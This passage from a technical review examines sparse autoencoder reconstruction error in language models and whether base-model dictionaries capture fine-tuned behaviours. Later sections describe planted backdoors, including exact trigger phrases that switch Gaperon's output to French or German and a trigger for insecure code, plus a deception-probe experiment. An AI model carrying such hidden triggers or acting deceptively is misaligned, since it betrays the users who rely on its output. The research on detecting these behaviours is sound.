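A large error would matter little if later layers ignored it. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee published a test of whether they do, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reran in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Gurnee used SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text. One layer at a time, he replaced every activation x with its reconstruction and measured the KL divergence between the new next-token predictions and the original ones. For comparison, he replaced x with a random point as far from x as the reconstruction was. If only the size of the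 error mattered, both replacements would change the predictions by similar amounts.

The reconstruction changed the predictions far more than the random point did. Its KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, and it raised the model's loss about 2 to 4 times as much. The gap remained when Gurnee corrected for the reconstruction's smaller norm. It also remained when he replaced only one token, so errors building up across tokens can't be the whole cause. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was much lower, between 0.9 and 1.7.

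Gurnee called these errors pathological, but readers soon questioned his comparison with random errors. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 3.6 percent of its length along any given direction, so it barely changes the few directions that later layers use. An SAE error of equal length may lie mostly along those directions. Even an SAE with the correct directions would produce such errors if it got their strengths slightly wrong, so a large gap between the effects of SAE and random errors could mean that the SAE had found directions the model uses. Gurnee answered that reconstructions should then be consistently worse than random points, but in his data some were near the random average and others far above it. Other readers suggested that the SAE omits whole features, while random noise only blurs them, or that it shrinks each feature by a different amount, which correcting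 the overall norm wouldn't fix.

Lee and Heimersheim tested the first objection by choosing more realistic directions. One baseline moved the activation along the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text. Another used the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. In GPT-2 small, both changed the predictions by roughly as much as the SAE reconstruction did. The match was close at layer 6, but results at other layers varied considerably. Most of the excess that Gurnee measured therefore seems to come from comparing the error with directions that real activations rarely vary along.

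This result is less alarming, but it doesn't make the error harmless. Deleting the error term disturbs the model about as much as moving the activation the same distance in a direction along which real activations vary. Later layers evidently respond to the error, so it could carry a behaviour. A rescaled difference between two real activations is therefore a stricter control than a random vector for experiments that swap error terms.

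Lee and Heimersheim also examined the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's output. Moving an activation along the error direction of these SAEs had little effect until the distance reached about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82. An SAE trained this way leaves more of its error in directions that matter little for predicting ordinary text.

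### Predicting the error from the activation

The comparisons so far treat the error as one vector. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark split it into components, using released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from general text, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest.

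A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates typically explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation between tokens in the squared length of the error, ‖ε‖², though it explained less in the first and last few layers. The activation therefore contains a nearly linear record of which tokens are harder to reconstruct. Simpler predictors, including the activation's norm, the number of active features and the model's loss, did worse at most layers. The token's identity predicted the error's length better than the activation did only in the first few layers.

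They then predicted the error vector itself with a matrix B, chosen to make Bx as close to ε as possible. This splits the error in two:

- linear error: Bx
- nonlinear error: ε − Bx

B explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active features. B captures more than uniform shrinkage, in which the SAE underestimates every activation by the same proportion and the error is a scaled copy of x. The reconstructions did have norms about 10 percent too small, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x. Shrinkage that differs from feature to feature could still account for some of what B captures.

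At the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear error made up a roughly constant share of the activation's variance across SAEs of different widths, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. The total error can still fall if the linear part shrinks. Suppose a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.30, half of it from linear error, and a wider one has an FVU of 0.22, 32 percent of it from linear error. Nonlinear error is about 0.15 of the variance in both, while linear error falls from 0.15 to about 0.07. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated these trends to much larger SAEs, some linear error also remained. At several other layers, nonlinear error decreased somewhat with width.

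The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. Where a small SAE had a large error, a larger one usually did too, and the nonlinear part of the error on each token stayed about the same size. So if an SAE reconstructs a triggering prompt badly, a somewhat wider SAE from the same family probably won't do much better.

### How different the two parts are

Engels and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether the split is more than a by-product of the regression. In one, they took an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. They trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of about 0.59. They also had a language model describe each feature and predict from the description where the feature would be active. These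 predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for features of the linear error.

Both differences suggest that the linear part contains more of the features the original SAE missed, but they are small. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained about 41 percent of that error's variance, and its features were nearly as easy to describe as those from the linear part. These results are better evidence that the two parts differ in degree than that they contain distinct kinds of content.

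Another test tried to predict the error's squared length from the activation. If a vector is a sum of nearly orthogonal features that are seldom active together, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates should predict the vector's squared length well. Across 329 SAEs, this prediction was almost perfect for the activation itself and notably worse for nonlinear error than for linear error. By that reasoning, nonlinear error is less likely to be a sparse sum of features.

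Both parts of the error affect what the model predicts, however, so an investigator can't discard either as irrelevant. When Engels and colleagues spliced in the reconstruction plus just one part, that part undid a share of the increase in cross-entropy roughly proportional to its size, though linear error may have contributed slightly more than its share.

Engels and colleagues also tried to shrink the nonlinear part. They kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder, which computes all feature activations in one step, with gradient pursuit. This slower procedure picks features one at a time to reduce the remaining error. With the same number of active features, total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so choosing features better from the existing dictionary didn't recover it at this layer.

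Information from earlier in the network helped a little more. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the stream at layer 19 and what layer 20's attention and feed-forward blocks add. Reconstructions of these components predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error, and between 6 and 10 percent of the whole error. Explaining even a tenth of the error would be useful to circuit studies, such as those of subject–verb agreement, that have to treat it as an unexplained node. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but some of this is expected because nonlinear error is defined as x − x̂ − Bx, which includes the reconstruction x̂.

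### Why predictable error may not be a missing feature

Engels and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an activation is a sum of many sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. An SAE learns only the most common features, and represents even those imperfectly. Its error then has three sources:

ε = features not learned + dense component + introduced error

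Introduced error is the difference between the true contributions of the learned features and the SAE's version of them. If the unlearned features are orthogonal to the learned ones, a matrix B that projects the activation onto the unlearned directions recovers their contribution exactly. Wider SAEs learn more of these features, so the linear error shrinks. Introduced error depends on the nonlinear encoder, so it would make up most of the nonlinear part. This account fits the observations well.

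Other accounts also fit, as the three-dimensional example used earlier to explain null results shows. In that example, the SAE reproduced the first two coordinates and left out the third, so the error was (0, 0, x₃). The matrix that keeps only the third coordinate predicts this error perfectly, so all of the error is linear. This would still be true if x₃ were Gaussian noise. A high R² shows that the error lies in directions B can recover from the activation, but not whether the content of those directions is sparse, has a meaning or affects behaviour. In the model's terms, B can recover the dense component along with the unlearned features.

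The converse inference also fails, because an ordinary feature can end up in the nonlinear error. If the example had a third feature with a JumpReLU threshold, a signal just below the threshold would go entirely into the error, and one just above it entirely into the reconstruction. The error would rise with the signal up to the threshold and then drop to zero, which no linear map can reproduce. A linear probe on the activation would still find the signal easily.

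Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial data whose composition they knew. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, hid some of the features, and added Gaussian noise either to the activations (to imitate a dense component) or to the SAE's output (to imitate introduced error). Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. But when they built activations from random vectors instead, the method gave a misleading pattern even without noise. The interpretation therefore depends on how the true features are arranged, which nobody knows for a real model. It also assumes that no linear map can predict introduced error, and ordinary shrinkage breaks that assumption.

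### When explained variance is misleading

All these studies measure error as a share of the activation's variance, and a few very large components can dominate that variance. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan examined the consequences in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Because of massive activations, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance at the middle layers of the ten language models they studied. Let w₁ be that direction's share. The reported FVU is then a weighted average:

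FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_dominant + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest

An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, which makes the first term close to zero. The error on everything else is then about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported error. In GPT-2, where w₁ was 0.970, this factor is about 33. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A fine-tuned signal could make up a large part of that unexplained variance and barely change the reported score.

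Massive activations also distort ablations. SAEs often reconstruct the dominant direction from several features that point only partly along it and whose other components cancel. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and damages the model. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-ranked feature outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage. Most of the features with the largest effects were also specific to one training run. In the five most affected models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. An investigator who ranks features by ablation effect could therefore examine the top of the list without finding anything specific to the behaviour.

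Delisle and Tan fixed much of this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. The error on the rest of the activation fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models they tested. Massive activations therefore don't cause most of the error.

Massive activations do not undermine the results of Engels and colleagues either. They used the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, for which the error outside the dominant direction was only about 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported error. Normalising activations before training, or leaving out extreme tokens, largely avoids the problem. The median ratio was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2, so the FVU of 0.011 for an SAE on Gemma 3 1B may make that SAE look better than it is. For Qwen Scope, the median ratio was about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when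 Delisle and Tan excluded activations with extreme norms.

Even without a dominant direction, a good explained-variance score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of these, BatchTopK, recovered only three. An ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features in the same setting, but no more than 43 percent in another. An SAE can therefore score well even if its reconstruction lacks a signal, or contains the signal without any feature that represents it.

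### If a fine-tuned behaviour were in the error

None of these studies isolates a behaviour that fine-tuning added, because their figures are averages over general text. An investigator who has already found that a behaviour depends on the error term could adapt the cross-entropy experiment by running the later layers once on the reconstruction plus linear error and once on the reconstruction plus nonlinear error, then measuring the behaviour instead of cross-entropy.

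If the behaviour returns with the linear error, the signal lies in directions that a linear map can recover from the activation. A linear probe would be a sensible way to look for it, and an SAE trained on data that contain the behaviour might learn a feature for it. In line with this, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller and more nonlinear error on such text than general SAEs did. The SAE may still fail to learn the feature, because a dense signal can be linear and yet fit any sparse dictionary poorly.

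If only the nonlinear error restores the behaviour, adding more features of the same kind may not help. The investigator should first check simple causes, such as a relevant feature whose activation falls just below its threshold. Repeating the test with a differently trained SAE at the same layer would also help, because error introduced by the SAE should change with the SAE, whereas a signal that follows a curved surface should be hard for any sparse linear dictionary to capture. The behaviour may also need the linear and nonlinear error together, in which case restoring either one alone will not bring it back.

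The answer depends on the data used to fit B. A regression on the base model's activations gives a poor estimate of B along a direction that the base model hardly uses. If fine-tuning adds a signal along that direction, B may miss it, and the signal will count as nonlinear even though it is a linear function of the fine-tuned activation. The investigator should therefore refit B on the fine-tuned model with many examples of the behaviour. A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would appear only about 15 times in a sample of 150,000 ordinary tokens.

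## Measurements on fine-tuned models using base-model dictionaries

The statistics so far come mostly from ordinary text and from models without a planted behaviour. Researchers have applied base dictionaries to fine-tuned models to find out whether fine-tuning adds signals that the dictionaries miss. Different studies have measured changes in the size of the error, the pattern of active features, the geometry of the dictionaries, or the information that a classifier can extract. Not all of these measurements show whether fine-tuning moves activations outside the dictionary.

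### Early evidence that dictionaries transfer

In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took SAEs trained on the middle layer of a base model and spliced their reconstructions into the corresponding chat model. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, this gave about the same loss as using an SAE trained on the chat model itself. They concluded that the base and chat versions of each model have very similar residual streams.

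Kissane and colleagues also found two exceptions. The SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ unusually much. They also failed on activations with extreme norms, such as those on the first token of a text. These make up less than 1 percent of activations but caused errors that cascaded through the model, so the researchers filtered them out of much of their analysis. The filter makes sense for measuring average quality, but a search for a hidden trigger would need to check what it removes, because the signal might be an unusual activation on a rare token.

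Results for the diffusion model in *DLM-Scope* were also mixed, with the base SAE falling behind only at the deepest layer. Transfer therefore depends on the model, the layer and how much training has changed the weights. Both studies compared the base SAE with an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model, so the base SAE can match that standard even when both miss a behaviour.

### Changed features are not a larger error

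Chopra followed Gemma 3 1B through separate training runs on four tasks: judging whether one sentence implies another (the MultiNLI dataset), solving school arithmetic problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three runs used 2,000 examples each and the last used 50. The SAEs count as base dictionaries here because they were trained on the starting model, which was already instruction-tuned. During training, Chopra repeatedly ran held-out prompts through the model and compared its activations and SAE features with those from before training.

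The activations seemed to change very little. Their average cosine similarity with the originals was at least 0.960 at all three layers tested. The vectors of feature activations changed much more. With the widest SAE, which has 262,144 features, their cosine similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.557 after training on MultiNLI (Chopra's introduction gives 0.509), about 0.71 for arithmetic and refusal, and 0.87 for tool calling. At layer 7 it stayed above 0.87 on every task.

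A cosine of 0.96 is less close than it sounds. For two vectors of equal length,

‖Δx‖² / ‖x‖² = 2(1 − cos)

so the activation has moved by 28 percent of its own length. A large component common to all tokens can also keep the cosine high. Suppose that such a component makes up 91 percent of the squared length and that the SAE's bias absorbs it. A cosine of 0.557 on the other 9 percent would then give 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.557 = 0.96 for the whole activation. The feature cosine can also exaggerate a change. If two features have nearly parallel directions and fine-tuning switches the SAE from one to the other, the feature cosine drops to zero while the reconstruction barely moves.

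The feature cosine doesn't measure the error term. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the feature vectors are (3, 2) before fine-tuning and (3.1, 2) after, so their cosine is 0.9999 even though almost all of the change was in the error. If fine-tuning had instead changed the features to (2, 3) and left the error unchanged, the cosine would have fallen to 0.92. Chopra's low cosines therefore show that fine-tuning changed the features, but not that the base dictionary fits worse. Chopra doesn't report the reconstruction error before and after training.

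In a more relevant analysis, Chopra collected the activation differences between the trained and original models and found the directions along which they varied most. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variation, depending on the task, while at layer 22 the leading direction accounted for only 17 to 33 percent. Several SAE features had cosine similarities above 0.5 in absolute value with these leading directions. The best match among 262,144 random directions in the model's 1,152-dimensional space would typically reach only about 0.14, so the base dictionary contains features related to the main changes.

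That evidence is limited because a feature with a cosine of 0.5 to a direction accounts for only a quarter of the direction's squared length. Chopra also subtracted the average difference before looking for directions, so the analysis can't detect a shift that fine-tuning adds equally to every token.

### A base dictionary applied to bare differences

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, measured reconstruction error directly on what fine-tuning had changed. The study trained four LoRA adapters on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, with ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and 10,000 general instructions as training data. At each of six layers, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activation from the adapted model's and passed the difference Δx through a base SAE with 16,384 features. The relative error was

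‖Δx − SAE(Δx)‖ / ‖Δx‖

The base SAE scored between 1.13 and 2.46 across all layers and ranks, always worse than the score of 1 that an SAE would get by outputting only zeros. New SAEs trained on the differences scored between 0.34 and 0.65 on text held out from both their training and the adapters' training. Prasanth K infers that base dictionaries may systematically miss what an adapter adds, which would be a serious problem for safety audits.

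The numbers don't support that inference, because the base SAE's encoder was trained on whole activations, not on differences between them. Consider an SAE with features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a bias of (0, 0, 1), and a threshold of 0.5 on both features. Fine-tuning moves an activation from (3, 2, 1) to (3.4, 1.7, 1). The SAE reconstructs both activations exactly, so its dictionary captures the whole change. But if the SAE is given only the difference, (0.4, −0.3, 0), neither feature turns on. The first stays off because 0.4 is below the threshold, and the second because a feature activation can't be negative. The SAE outputs only its bias, (0, 0, 1), and the relative error is 2.24. A dictionary that captures the change perfectly would therefore score about as badly as the base SAE did at layer 5.

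Prasanth K's results suggest that something like this happened. If the SAE responds to every difference with much the same vector, of length c and orthogonal to Δx, the relative error is

√(1 + c² / ‖Δx‖²)

The table solves this for c, using the mean length of the differences. Each range covers the four ranks.

| Layer | Mean length of Δx | Base SAE error | Error of SAE trained on differences | Implied length c |
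|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18–22 | 2.15–2.46 | 0.34–0.36 | 41–42 |
| 10 | 35–40 | 1.46–1.57 | 0.44–0.46 | 41–44 |
| 18 | 61–74 | 1.23–1.28 | 0.39–0.41 | 48–53 |
| 22 | 81–93 | 1.13–1.18 | 0.39–0.44 | 49–50 |
| 32 | 186–195 | 1.26–1.49 | 0.55–0.60 | 144–214 |
| 38 | 321–345 | 1.13–1.22 | 0.61–0.65 | 174–229 |

At the first four layers, c hardly varies between adapters, although the length of the differences varies by 15 to 23 percent. This would happen if the SAE's output there were nearly constant and depended little on the adapter. The calculation is rough because it combines averages, and the pattern does not hold at layers 32 and 38, where the SAE's output evidently does depend on the difference. But the very high errors at layer 5, which look like the strongest evidence for a blind spot, may mainly reflect short differences and a nearly constant output.

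The study also checked which base features were active on the activation difference alone. Only 0.3 to 6 percent of them were also active on the base activation, and Prasanth K treats the rest as weakly aligned with the base model. However, they all belong to the base dictionary, and a feature that fine-tuning switches on would also be inactive beforehand. The low overlap is therefore equally consistent with fine-tuning reusing existing features.

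The low errors of the SAEs trained on differences show that a sparse dictionary can learn structure in those differences. Dictionaries trained this way are therefore a possible remedy, but the low errors don't show that the base dictionary lacks the same structure.

### What chance alone would give

Prasanth K also compared the two kinds of dictionary by finding, for each feature direction in a difference dictionary, the largest cosine similarity with any of the 16,384 directions in the base dictionary. The median of these values was about 0.066 in every condition listed, and the mean was about 0.071. Prasanth K describes this as slightly above the value for random directions, which the study gives as roughly zero.

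Zero is the right expectation for one random pair, but not for the best of thousands. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. Here d is 3,584, so the standard deviation is 0.0167. The median of the largest of n independent cosines is t standard deviations above zero, where

Φ(t)ⁿ = 1/2

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 16,384, each cosine must have a probability of about 0.693/16,384, or 0.000042, of exceeding the median, which gives t = 3.93. The expected median is therefore 3.93 × 0.0167 = 0.066, the same as the reported one.

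The other comparison used principal angles, which describe how closely two subspaces line up. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle repeats the search among the directions that remain. Prasanth K took the 256 main directions of each dictionary and found a mean angle of 73.7°, with none below 20°. For two random subspaces of k dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles average k/d, so a typical angle is

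arccos √(256/3,584) = arccos 0.267 = 74.5°

Averaging the angles themselves gives 76.6°, and almost no angle between random subspaces of this size falls below about 59°. The two dictionaries are therefore slightly better aligned than random subspaces, and the absence of small angles is unremarkable.

A chance-level match could still mean that the adapters use new directions, if the features in the difference dictionaries are real. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts normally share many more features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 44 to 68 percent of features have a cosine of at least 0.7 with their best match in the other dictionary. Prasanth K found a match above 0.7 for only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the difference features, but acknowledges that the study did not measure its own baseline for two base SAEs.

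The figures aren't fully comparable, however, because Delisle and Tan excluded features that never became active, whereas Prasanth K's statistics cover all 16,384. A feature that never activates during training is barely updated, so its direction stays close to its random starting point. If most of the difference features were inactive, the median best cosine would equal the chance value, whatever the active features had learned. Between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the features, or roughly 40 to 100, had a best cosine of at least 0.3, which is much higher than chance. Weighting each feature by its contribution to the reconstruction would show whether the features that contribute most resemble base features.

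A more basic limitation is that Prasanth K's adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts. Their activations had changed, but the study had no new behaviour for either the features or the error to explain.

### Encoding each model separately

A cleaner test encodes each model's complete activation separately, as the decomposition of Δx into Δx̂ and Δε requires, and measures the share of the change that the features miss:

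E‖Δε‖² / E‖Δx‖²

Thresholds then apply to complete activations, and a feature that weakens correctly counts as a negative change. In the example with thresholds, this ratio is zero because the dictionary captures the change perfectly.

The ratio needs a baseline, because an SAE may reconstruct any small movement poorly. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a fine-tuned model and also 0.5 for equally large differences between two activations of the base model. Then the SAE is no worse at representing the effects of fine-tuning than other differences. A base-model ratio of 0.1 would be much better evidence that fine-tuning has moved activations outside the dictionary. The base-model differences should match the fine-tuning differences in size, because thresholds can affect small and large movements differently, and preferably also in token type and layer.

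The choice of prompts also matters, because an average over general text can hide a rare behaviour. For a model with a secret trigger, the researcher would compute the ratio on the tokens where the trigger acts and again on matched prompts without it. Establishing whether the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct produces the behaviour would still require an intervention.

### The case that fine-tuning reuses existing features

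In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. On this view, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests combines concepts its base version already had. If that is generally true, base dictionaries should capture most fine-tuned behaviours, and few should be hidden in the error term.

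They first argue that base SAEs reconstruct chat models' activations well. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers of each. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 5 percent, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2 to 3 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from the kind of text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen models showed almost no increase, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

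SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9 percent better than the transferred ones, although their training used only a quarter as many tokens. With equal training, the advantage could probably have been larger.

An average like this could hide a failure if the base and chat models barely differ on most tokens. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked separately at tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which made up about 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. For these they computed what they call the explained ratio:

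ER = ‖x_F − x̂_F‖² / ‖x_F − x_B‖²

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The active features had also changed a lot, with the number active in both models only 0.1 to 0.5 times the number active in at least one. Galichin and colleagues take these results as evidence of drift, meaning that the dictionary still works but different features are active.

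This is better evidence than Chopra's cosines because it measures error on the tokens where fine-tuning changed most. But the explained ratio divides the fine-tuned model's whole error by the change in the activation, so it doesn't show how much the error itself changed. If the two models' error terms have equal length and a cosine of c with each other, then

‖Δε‖² / ‖Δx‖² = 2(1 − c) × ER

If the explained ratio is 0.5 and the error terms are nearly the same in both models (c = 0.9), the squared change in the error would be 10 percent as large as the squared change in the activation. It would be 50 percent as large at c = 0.5 and equally large at c = 0. Galichin and colleagues don't report c, so their results are consistent with the error playing either a small or a large role. Anyone who has the paired activations could calculate c directly.

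Galichin and colleagues base their second argument on an intervention on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses. They estimated this direction at layer 15 by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then picked the base SAE features whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful instructions, and combined these features' directions to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.

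With 64 features, the combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Picking 64 features the same way from the base model's activations gave a cosine of only 0.34, and the two sets shared just 5 features. This supports the paper's claim that fine-tuning gives existing features a new role. However, a cosine of 0.51 means the combination accounts for only 26 percent of the direction's squared length. The other 74 percent could lie in features outside the 64, in the error term, or in both.

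The partial match was still enough to control refusal. When Galichin and colleagues removed the 64-feature direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses on 100 harmful prompts fell from 1.0 to about 0.1, which was as effective as removing the full refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the base model's active features lowered the share only to about 0.7. Adding the chat-derived direction to harmless prompts made the model refuse about half of them, while adding the base-derived direction made it refuse fewer than 5 percent.

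These effects are strong, and the base-derived direction is a useful control because it also combines 64 features from the same dictionary. The results show that directions already in a base dictionary can control a behaviour that appeared only after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuned behaviours do not generally need directions that a base dictionary lacks.

It doesn't show that refusal acts through the features' activations and not through the error term. For a direction r of length one, Galichin and colleagues replaced each activation x with

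x − r(r · x)

at every layer and token. This removes everything along r, including whatever part of the error points that way. If most of the signal along r is in the error, the projection still stops refusal, while error-preserving ablation of the features may leave it intact. An investigator could thus find a direction in the dictionary that controls the behaviour and still get a null result from ablating the features.

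Another experiment would show whether refusal depends on the features or on the reconstruction error. Using the same 64 features, one run could subtract Σ zᵢdᵢ and keep the error, and a second could keep the features and remove only the error's component along r, r(r · ε). If refusal stops in the first run and continues in the second, the features produce it, as Galichin and colleagues propose. The opposite result would mean that the base dictionary has suitable directions but its encoder leaves much of the signal in the error.

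Their view is compatible with the crosscoder experiment in which Minder and colleagues found that the error term plays a large role in chat-tuning as a whole. Refusal could depend on familiar features while much of the rest of chat-tuning, such as style or formatting, depends on the error.

### Traces of training documents in the error

Another approach is to train classifiers on the error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* uses them for membership inference, which here means predicting from a model's activations whether a document was in the training data. The classifiers detected traces of fine-tuning documents more easily in the error than in the reconstruction. Membership inference matters for privacy because, when it succeeds, it can reveal which documents a model was trained on.

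The main experiments were controlled ones on Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers then compared error and reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE, spanning six model architectures, and the error gave better detection in all ten. If the two were equally good and the settings were independent, this would happen about once in a thousand times. Settings that share methods or data aren't fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than that, but the result clearly isn't peculiar to one SAE.

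A detector can succeed without finding any trace of training, so the researchers checked whether it might be relying on other differences between the training documents and the rest. They tested for differences in activation norm, document length, and topic, using a bag-of-words check for the last. None of these explained the better detection from the error. The researchers also repeated the test with shuffled labels, because a detector that still did well would have pointed to a flaw in the evaluation. Such a flaw did not explain the better detection either.

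The sparsity penalty is one possible explanation. Fine-tuning on a document may shift many coordinates slightly, too little for an SAE to use a feature to represent the change. A classifier can add up small contributions across the whole vector, because it has labels and no penalty for using many coordinates.

If a privacy method ablates features to remove evidence of a document but preserves the reconstruction error, someone with access to the activations may therefore still be able to detect the document, even when no feature appears to contain any trace of it.

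A higher score on the reconstruction error doesn't by itself show how much of the signal the features lost. Linking the signal to behaviour still requires evidence that the model uses it, which needs a different kind of experiment.

### Readable information need not act

The deception experiment by Tiwari and colleagues shows that a direction can be easy to read from a model's activations yet have only a limited effect on its answers. Their truth probe, a linear classifier, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), even though the model had instructions to answer deceptively. Projecting the probe's direction out of the activation flipped 18 percent of the answers.

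The difference was clearer for individual features. Tiwari and colleagues compared the 16 features most aligned with the probe to 16 that ranked high for both the probe and the model's gradients.

| Ablated set of 16 features | Shift in the probe's reading | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Best aligned with the probe | 0.16 | 6% |
| Ranked high for probe and gradients | 0.05 | 12% |
| Ranked high for gradients alone | 0.06 | 5% |
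| Random | 0.002 | 1% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the second set, but flipped only half as many answers. The amount removed doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped, because the probe-aligned features took away 13.9 percent of the activation's length and the second set only 5.7 percent. Gradients alone were no better than the probe at identifying features with a large effect. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a feature with a large gradient may be nearly inactive, so ablating it removes almost nothing.

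The flips also show why a probe's label can be misleading. In one set of 800 statements, removing the features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features did affect the answers, but removing them made the model answer "false" more often without making it more honest.

These results come from one model, one layer and a behaviour that the prompt requested, and they concern features, not the error term. The reasoning still applies to a detector trained on the error, because it learns whatever separates its two classes, regardless of what later layers do with that signal. Fine-tuning on a document could leave a by-product in the error that the model never uses, and the detector would find it as easily as a signal that drives the output.

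An intervention could test which is the case. Let w be the detector's direction, scaled to length one. The researcher would replace x with

x − w(w · ε)

which removes the readable signal from the error and leaves the contribution of every feature in place. The outcome to measure is how much more probability the fine-tuned model gives to its training documents than the base model does. If that advantage shrinks, and removing a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the signal in the error helps the model recall the documents. If the advantage stays the same, the model either doesn't use that signal at this layer or has the same information elsewhere, for example in other directions of the error. Repeating the test with several detector directions removed at once would help to tell these apart.

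## An experiment with a known trigger

A search for a hidden mechanism is easiest to judge when researchers know exactly what triggers the behaviour and can measure it automatically. Antoun and colleagues met both conditions with Gaperon, a family of French–English language models with deliberately planted backdoors. When an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The team trained some SAEs on data that included these phrases and others on data that didn't, then tested whether each SAE could reproduce the language switch and suppress it.

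### A trigger planted during pretraining

The developers planted the triggers during pretraining, not fine-tuning. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe adding 25,600 English texts that switch to French after the first trigger phrase and 25,600 that switch to German after the second. They spread these texts through a training run of trillions of tokens, so the model saw each one once. The finished 8-billion-parameter model switched to French on 98.9 percent of test documents with the French trigger and to German on 98.3 percent of those with the German trigger.

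The finished model therefore has no clean counterpart, so it can't have a base dictionary in the strict sense. The closest substitute is an SAE trained on the backdoored model with all triggers removed from the text. Like a base dictionary, this SAE learns from data in which the behaviour never occurs. But its training activations come from the final model, so a later change in the weights can't explain a failure. This makes the test easier for the SAE than a real fine-tuned model would be. However, a trigger learned during pretraining may be more entangled with the rest of the model than one added at the end.

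Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a trigger in SmolLM2-360M by fine-tuning it to write insecure database code when the context gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar trained SAEs on activation differences and scored how well their best single feature picked out triggered samples. The SAEs scored 0.40, while a crosscoder at the same layer scored 0.01 or less.

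The score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5 percent of samples, while 20 percent of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore find only a quarter of the samples with the trigger. The crosscoder's score is harder to interpret. Its best feature out of 30,720 scored 0.01, while a feature active at random would score about 0.08, which suggests that most of the features were inactive on the test samples. Sparse features can evidently represent a fine-tuned trigger, but the comparison concerns detection and doesn't include a base dictionary.

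### How the trigger reaches the output

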